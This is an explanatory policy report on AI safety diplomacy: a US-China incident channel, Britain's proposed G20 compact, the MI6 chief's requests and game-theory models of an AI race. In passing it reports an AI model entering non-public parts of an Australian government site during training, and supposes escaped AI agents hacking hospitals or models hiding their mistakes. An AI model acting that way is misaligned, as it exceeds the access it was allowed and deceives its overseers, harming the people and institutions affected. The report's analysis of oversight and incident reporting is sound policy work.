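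China has sometimes cooperated on military communication. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Li Zuocheng took calls from his American counterpart, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, who telephoned to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. China also agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts.

China is more likely to answer an AI warning than most of the calls it has left unanswered. Clinton wanted to apologise after the embassy bombing in 1999, and Jiang lost little by making him wait. A warning about escaped AI agents would help China protect its own computers, so it would lose something by ignoring the message. Getting an answer would be harder if the incident had already killed people. If patients had died in Chengdu, for example, China's leaders would probably be as angry as they were in 1999, and might suspect that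 the accident was deliberate. A rule requiring a duty officer to acknowledge every message, whatever the political mood, would help most in that situation. It would be harder to negotiate than the line itself, because Beijing would have to give up the option of staying silent.

It is uncertain how the United States would respond to a warning from China. American officials might suspect a Chinese company of disguising an attack as an accident, and strained relations might make them slow to reply.

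### What would allies learn?

The September texts mention no other country. If Beijing warned Washington about a runaway model, nothing would oblige Washington to tell London, Tokyo or Brussels, and China might well ask it not to. An accident could also harm an ally without either government using the channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a training exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American company and an Australian victim, so a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

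Close allies have other ways to learn about accidents. Britain and Australia share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes, and companies sometimes disclose accidents themselves. But an intelligence partner may not know about an accident, or may choose not to share what it knows. Countries outside intelligence-sharing arrangements, including most of those whose public services run on American or Chinese models, would have to rely on companies to disclose accidents honestly or on the news.

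Allies still gain something if the channel works, because a misunderstanding between the United States and China would endanger them too. They could gain more by asking Washington to pass on any warning about systems they also use. Washington would not need Beijing's consent to share a warning that came from an American company. Britain also wants its own hotline with China.

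## What is Britain trying to do, and what can it offer?

Britain wants the G20 to adopt an agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact, at the summit Britain will host in November 2027. It also wants its own crisis hotline with China. It can offer skilled testers and its year chairing the G20. But Britain has no frontier developer of its own and no law on frontier models, so it has to persuade Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies.

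### The four guardrails

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He was answering Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier. In a transcript he published the same day, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne welcomes Burnham's four principles and points out that many of them echo the committee's report. Burnham had no draft agreement to show, and called the principles "the start of a conversation about global guardrails".

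The guardrail on control has two parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. No developer can yet promise the first part for much more capable systems. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports Evan Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does not have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The second part would be easier to turn into a rule. The rule could require developers to record what their agents do, check the records, and show in a drill that they can stop every agent within a set time. Governments would still have to decide how much checking is enough. Burnham has not said whether a developer could read only one in 2,000 flagged records, as Anthropic does.

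Under the guardrail on transparency, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. Burnham has not defined an incident, set a deadline or said which government an American company should report to. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will make essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty falls on the victim, so if an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack, while the developer, who might know the cause, could stay silent. The bill does not yet cover government services. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should, although hackers had just attacked the benefits department.

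Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps "embedded within the AI labs". Anthropic tried something similar in October 2026, as Lin describes, when it gave six researchers from METR about as much access as its own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require it to omit some information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would really accept his principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to them directly and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. Even those people may resist a particular inspector. The Compact would need rules on who chooses and pays the experts, what a company may redact, and whether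 a bad finding delays a release. It would also need to specify whether foreign experts could enter a Chinese laboratory, or whether Washington would have to trust Chinese experts.

The last guardrail is that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot check who uses them, as it could if it kept the model closed. Read literally, the guardrail would stop developers from releasing the most capable models openly, which is how most Chinese companies release theirs. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Burnham has not said whether he wants to go that far. A narrower rule, which China would probably find easier to accept, could make developers remove the most dangerous abilities before they publish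 the weights, as Moonshot tried to do with the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Standards for Miami and help for other countries

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. It would help most by supplying specific numbers and definitions, such as how many hours a developer has to report an escaped agent, or which safeguards testers should switch off when they measure a model's hacking skills. The standards are "for discussion", so Burnham is not asking leaders to adopt them at the Miami summit, which the United States is chairing.

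In Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles that drew on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These already called for safeguards that let people make the final decision where appropriate. If the Manchester Compact only repeated that humans must stay in control, it would add little to what the two presidents accepted seven years ago.

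Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. A country with no testers of its own might ask the institute to examine an open model before using it in hospitals, or to train its officials to test it themselves. Such practical help could win support for the Compact from governments that care little about recursive self-improvement. Burnham has not explained who would pay, who would get help first or whether China could apply. AISI would also have to find the staff, because testers working for other governments would have less time to examine new frontier models.

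### What the MI6 chief asked for

At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, argued for cooperation with China on AI. She wants the two countries to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation, and to share an understanding that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Chinese government has "a valuable voice" in managing AI's risks and opportunities.

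Metreweli said in the same speech that China was still a security challenge for Britain, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She wants to talk to it anyway because no government can manage AI's risks alone. The challenge includes hacking. In March 2024 the British government said that hackers linked to the Chinese state had probably broken into the Electoral Commission, which held details of about 40 million voters. Beijing denied it. Such suspicions are no obstacle to a hotline, which countries need more when they distrust each other, but they make joint testing harder because it could reveal methods useful to hackers.

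She made three requests of developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai":

- Let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release.
- Put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, for instance by letting them use it before anyone else.
- Keep a person at the point of decision as AI systems become more autonomous.

She wants the testing done before release because, she said, "released models cannot be recalled." All three are requests, and a developer that refused would face no penalty.

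Metreweli went further than Britain's own testers when she called recursive self-improvement "imminent". Six days earlier, AISI's directors had written that it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. She may have been drawing on secret intelligence, or she may have been using looser language. The directors' wording is the safer guide because they published some of their evidence.

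Intelligence services often talk to hostile governments when diplomats cannot, so it is less odd than it may seem for a spy chief to propose a hotline. The official text of *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026) mentions "quiet channels" to adversaries who are often just as worried about the changes in the world. Chinese officials may still be wary of an idea from MI6. In 2024 China's Ministry of State Security twice publicly accused the service of recruiting spies in China.

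### Talks between London and Beijing

British and Chinese ministers have met often since the start of 2025, but the best-known results concern trade and travel. In January 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, went to Beijing to revive an economic dialogue that had lapsed in 2019. The Treasury valued the resulting agreements at £600 million over five years. The next month China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came to London for the countries' first strategic dialogue since 2018.

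In January 2026 Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing in eight years. He secured visa-free travel for British visitors and a lower Chinese tariff on whisky. Xi proposed joint research in fields including AI, bioscience and clean energy. Joint AI research would help both countries develop the technology, but it would not in itself make it safer.

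Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, discussed AI in Shenzhen around the start of June. Liu (2026), the director of a robotics programme there, described their conversation in a newspaper article, *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*. Liu argued that Britain's strengths in science, law and governance could help shape the rules for AI, while China would contribute manufacturing, robotics and scale. The article is friendly, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

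As far as is known, these visits achieved little on AI safety. They did not produce a crisis hotline, or Metreweli would not have needed to call for one in December. Europeans TODAY noted that she announced no agreement or timetable.

A hotline to Beijing would be useful to Britain because Washington doesn't have to pass on warnings it receives from China. If a Chinese company's AI agents hacked British hospitals, London could ask Beijing directly who was running them and how to stop them. China would have less to gain because British companies own hardly any frontier models, so Britain would have to offer other information. AISI could tell Beijing when it found a dangerous ability in a Chinese open-weight model, and Britain's cyber defence agency could share the signs of a spreading AI-assisted attack. Such warnings would help China protect its own hospitals and banks.

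### Good testers, voluntary access

AISI is Britain's strongest asset. It has examined dozens of frontier models, runs some of the hardest hacking tests, and coordinates the international testing network. People abroad rely on its measurements. For example, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) uses AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills to urge American policymakers to support safer open models. Producing figures that are trusted in Washington gives the British government some influence on the discussion, even if it builds no models itself.

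Britain also has unusually good access to the AI companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, and in 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two days before he spoke to MPs, Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research. But the memoranda do not oblige the companies to share their models, and Anthropic has reportedly withheld its latest one from AISI.

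The latest Budget added £500 million for AI security to an earlier £200 million, but the money has to cover frontier model testing as well as AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and MI5, the domestic security service, opened an AI threat centre in October. Metreweli said that AISI receives 0.004% of global spending on AI (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*). That is 4p in every £1,000. A testing body needs far less money than the companies it examines because it doesn't build data centres or train frontier models, but it has to compete with those companies for staff.

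### What a G20 chair can do

The country that chairs the G20 sets its agenda, hosts the preparatory meetings and usually writes the first draft of the leaders' statement. The membership suits Burnham's purpose because it includes both the United States and China, and because negotiating among about 20 governments is far easier than among the UN's 193. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text, and a leaders' statement is a political promise with no legal force.

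Gordon Brown used Britain's chairing of the G20 in 2009 to contain the damage from the financial crisis (Rogers 2026, *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*). The leaders he brought to London also created the Financial Stability Board. They had a strong reason to agree, because banks had already failed and their economies were shrinking. Burnham is asking for an agreement before any comparable disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only once a crisis has made the harm from inaction too great to ignore. The 2009 summit fits that warning. If the warning is right, Britain's draft standards could still be useful when a crisis comes, because governments in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready.

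The G20 is also weaker than it was in 2009. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and Rogers thinks Britain may have to save the forum as well as lead it. He suggests starting with the Commonwealth, which includes the G20 members India, Canada, Australia and South Africa. That could give Britain early supporters from outside Europe, though India has its own AI ambitions and is unlikely to follow Britain automatically.

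Time is also short. Sputnik's *媒體：2027年G20峰會主題將是制定人工智能全球標準* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an article in The Economist, dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone keeps doubling in under five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. A standard that names particular abilities could be out of date before anyone signs it. Barker (2026) adds in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timetable could shift dramatically.

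### Britain has little to bargain with

Britain depends on American companies for its most capable AI models and for much of the cloud computing that its government and businesses use, so it is risky to annoy Washington. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology partnership with Britain, three months after signing it, because of complaints about food standards and a British tax on digital companies. A dispute over AI rules could bring similar pressure, since most of the companies that would have to obey them are American.

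Britain's influence over Beijing is weaker still. It buys only about 2% of China's goods exports, and it has no large AI industry whose technology it could threaten to withhold. Britain can offer China respectability, and perhaps a say in drafting the rules, but China already has seats at the UN and an AI organisation of its own.

Britain could fix its lack of an AI law by itself. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later Britain still has no such law. A short act could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it first and to report serious incidents. Companies might respond by launching their models later in Britain than elsewhere, as Meta did with one model in the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty about European rules. But without a law, Burnham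 is asking other countries at the G20 to accept what he has not yet required at home, and a Chinese or American negotiator is bound to mention this.

### The case for middle powers acting together

A group of middle powers would have more to bargain with than Britain alone. An AI company can delay a launch in one medium-sized country without losing much, but it would lose far more by delaying in Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia if they all asked for the same tests. Companies would also benefit, because one set of tests would be cheaper than six. Some middle powers also control parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

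Chatham House observed in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. Cyber defence looks like the easiest place to start. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger together. One country's warning about a new attack can protect the others within hours, and countries can share such warnings without permission from Washington or Beijing.

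The group would find it harder to agree on what to demand of the companies. France wants to rely less on American technology, while Japan depends on the United States for its defence and has less reason to risk a quarrel. Washington could offer one member early access to a new model in return for dropping the common position, and most governments would be tempted. The Netherlands and South Korea are unlikely to cut off chip supplies over a testing dispute, because their own companies would lose billions. The group could obtain better information and earlier access, but it couldn't stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control through the G20, but needs American and Chinese support.

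### How Washington and Beijing might respond

Neither the US nor China is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the Manchester Compact, so the best evidence of their views is what they have said about similar ideas.

Burnham has tried hard not to alarm the Americans. On his way to meet Trump in September, he promised a measured approach and said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". In November, Burnham told MPs that he was using Trump's own word, "guardrails", so that "we are all talking the same language". Using Trump's word may help with the president, but it is less likely to help with his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who rejects global governance of AI whatever it is called.

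Beijing should find the principle of human control easy to accept. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's speech in Shanghai in July put openness first among four views on international AI development, and security and controllability second. In Webster's reading, the Chinese government knows that the two can conflict, insists on having both, and has not yet decided how to balance them. If the Compact treated open release as a danger in itself, Chinese officials could see it as a disguised attempt to give American companies a commercial advantage.

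Burnham has said that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China allow it to be an "honest broker". China has reason to doubt this, because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and Metreweli said in Doha that MI6 works with American partners on AI. The United States and China also talk directly now, so they do not need Britain to pass messages between them. Britain would be more useful writing a technical text, so that neither rival is its author. According to Sputnik, Burnham concedes that it will not be easy to design controls acceptable to both.

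Incident reporting is the guardrail most likely to survive the negotiations, because the two governments have already agreed to an incident channel. They still have to decide what counts as an incident, and if AISI proposes a clear definition before Miami, they could adopt it without conceding anything to each other. Independent checks inside laboratories would be much harder to agree on, because both governments would have to let outsiders see technology they each regard as a strategic asset.

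## How could a race between rivals make a catastrophe more likely?

A race makes a catastrophe more likely if safety work takes time and each competitor fears losing more than it fears an accident. Suppose an American company has a new model that can carry out long research projects alone. Its testers want two more months to find out whether the model hides its mistakes, but its managers expect a Chinese rival to release something similar in three weeks. If they wait, the company may lose customers and the United States may lose a military advantage, whereas releasing the model now may well cause no harm. The rival's managers face the same choice, so both companies may release models that neither would have risked releasing without a competitor.

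Developers also slow down when they use computers for safety research instead of training, or pay people to check what AI agents are doing. Some safety work makes commercial sense because customers don't want an agent that deletes their database. Competition mostly threatens precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers hardly notice these precautions and their absence would mainly hurt other people.

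### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two simple games show how rivals can end up racing. In both, the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
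| United States races | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by racing instead of 8. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing instead of 0. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 8 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

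Now suppose that any race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both countries with 0. That halves the value of every outcome in which somebody races, and the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. If the United States is confident that China will hold back, it does best by holding back too, because it gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get by racing. If it expects China to race, it does best by racing too. The two countries can therefore settle on 8 each or get stuck on 1 each, depending on what they expect of each other.

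With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 20%, because a prize of 10 is then worth less than 8 on average. Cooperation becomes easier as the danger rises further. At a 30% chance of disaster, the United States would have to be about 58% sure that China was holding back before it did the same, but at a 50% chance it would only have to be 25% sure.

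The remedy depends on whether the AI race is more like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, governments mainly need reassurance, so talks and modest checks could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to deter cheating, such as penalties or the threat of racing in return. The threat of racing works only if there is a next round, and there may not be one if the first country to build a very powerful AI gains a permanent lead.

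*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone immediately becomes less secure. The danger of losing control of AI counts for less because it lies in the future. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. People who want to win that race believe superintelligence could defeat any army. If they are right, losing control of it would be fatal for the winner too.

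Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races anyway. The government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back.

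Different decisions about AI may also fit different models from game theory. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models based on game theory, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This fits what Washington and Beijing have done so far. They have agreed to set up a channel for warnings, where each side loses little if the other fails to use it, but they have not agreed to limit what they build.

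Leaders act on the risk they perceive. President Trump has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a hoax, and Chinese policymakers mostly regard the technology as governable. If leaders on both sides put the chance of disaster at 5%, they will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even if the real chance is 50%. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help cooperation as much as better relations between the two governments.

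### The "racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

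Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. To overtake, the second team has to make up that gap by taking fewer precautions, so its safety has to be just under *s* − *D*. It has two options:

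- If it overtakes, its own AI succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *D*.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. The second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*. This is true when *se* is no more than *D*, or equivalently when *s* is no more than *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

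With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, for example, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.5 and stay ahead. If it chose 0.6, the second team could overtake with a safety level of 0.5. Overtaking would be worth 0.5 to the second team, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The table gives the chance of disaster for this and other cases.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
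|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | None |
| 0.2 | 50% | None | None |
| 0.1 | None | None | None |

Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 removes the danger entirely in the first column because the second team no longer thinks that winning is worth the extra risk. Neither team has become any better at building safe AI. A lead of 0.1 equals what a team could gain by giving up a tenth of complete safety. Nobody knows how many months that would be, so the table cannot be used to convert a measured American lead into a probability of disaster.

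Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. In their results, the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The table below applies their formulas to two teams. "Spread" is the range over which the teams' abilities can vary, and a spread of 2 means this range is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

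| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, spread 2 | None | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, spread 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while one that knows nothing can only guess whether doing so would make a difference. But full knowledge isn't always the most dangerous case. In the second row, the race is safer when both teams know both abilities than when each knows only its own.

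These results do not show that governments should hide their AI progress from each other. They concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, not of how careful it is, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Each team in their model also chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two companies speed up or slow down at any time, and finds that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A company that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

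In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading AI gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, AI companies always race. If it is high, they hold back out of self-interest. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Faster progress in safety research and more patience both make restraint easier. But the companies in the model care only about losing their own profits in a disaster, so a risk too low to slow them down could still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

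Armstrong and colleagues say their model leaves out several things, including uncertainty about teams' abilities, differences in enmity between pairs of teams, and changes over time. The model also treats the race as over once one team finishes, and the losers no longer matter. In reality, several companies would probably have powerful AI within months of each other, and some might publish the weights. In the model, teams cannot make agreements or steal from each other, and they can always achieve complete safety by accepting slower progress. AISI's doubts about present safety techniques suggest that even a company with plenty of time might not be able to achieve it. The model is useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

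### Have developers weakened their safety promises because of rivals?

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best-documented case. In 2023 the company had promised to pause the training or release of a model if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops this promise and separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

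One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they would help anyone make a weapon. The company added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. One example was a standard for protecting models against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

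Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, but its own safeguards are weaker. A player in a stag hunt would make the second promise, since the company will be careful if it can see that the others are.

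The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The company did not remove any safeguard already in use, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

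Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework that some safeguards benefit society much less if other companies don't adopt them.

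There is also some evidence of hurried releases. When DeepSeek caused a sensation in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". That April the Financial Times reported that testers had been getting only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. It said people familiar with the work blamed competition, while OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to greater efficiency, including automation. Both explanations may be partly true, but a tester who has only a few days is likely to miss problems that take weeks to find.

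Experiments can isolate the effect of competition better than company histories can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players made more unsafe choices when they were losing. Unsafe development earns more points in every round but adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before accounting for the accumulated risk, and are worse off than the safe pair once that risk passes about 13%. Falling behind may affect real AI companies differently, because the people who run them have more information than the players and far more to lose.

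These cases show that competition has weakened promises and probably shortened some tests, but nobody has shown that it caused a particular accident. Most of the rivals are American, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and the laboratories have since proposed common limits. Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

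### Is China close behind?

Chinese models are months behind American ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both estimates are longer than the 93-day gap Raschka measured between public models.

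The two countries are much further apart in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and used the units' size to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contained. They concluded that the data centre had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

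Cottier and Bye are 90% confident that Horinger has between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, or very roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

National estimates also put the United States ahead, which a comparison of two sites cannot establish on its own. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the figure at nine times. The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by using American chips that they bought before the export controls, smuggled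 in or rented abroad.

China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, attributes this to talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls and distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, Chinese companies can follow closely but would find it hard to overtake, because they could not copy a model that did not exist yet.

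Computing power could matter even more once AI does most AI research. Parrack argues that a country with more chips could then run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down now without losing its advantage. He acknowledges that this could go wrong if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if the export controls failed. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, likewise argues that the United States has room to slow down, but that it would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

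A country can also race against a rival that is well behind. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand new long-range missiles. Fear of China could likewise push Washington to hurry even if Chinese developers lacked the chips to catch up.

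### Would a bigger lead make the leader safer?

Anthropic's *2028* paper predicts that in a close race, companies would release models before taking prudent safety measures, and governments would avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It argues that the United States should lengthen its lead to between 12 and 24 months, which would give developers time to make their models safe and give Washington more influence over Beijing in safety talks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case for extending the lead to gain time.

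The race model supports part of this argument, since a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a rival had been about to release an equally capable model, Anthropic would have lost more by waiting, and the delay would have protected fewer people.

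Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead in the race to superintelligence cannot be both safe and large. If superintelligence could defeat any army, China would see a large American lead as a threat to its survival and might attack or sabotage the American project. China would have less reason to do so if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare. Chinese spies might also steal the model, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project, and suddenly erase the lead. Even a complete American victory would give a few people enormous power over their own country, which would undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

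This reply depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly and giving its owner a decisive military advantage. If AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up well enough to defend themselves, and an American lead is less frightening. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finishing line and expects the contest to continue. The two papers therefore disagree most about what happens if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which could turn a general lead of 12 to 24 months into a decisive one.

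How a country gets its lead also matters. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity. Suppose new export controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but also raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 by making each side more afraid of the other's victory. The chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 60%. If enmity stayed at 0.2, the same controls would remove the danger. Nobody has measured how much export controls increase enmity, so the model can't be used to tell whether they make the race safer.

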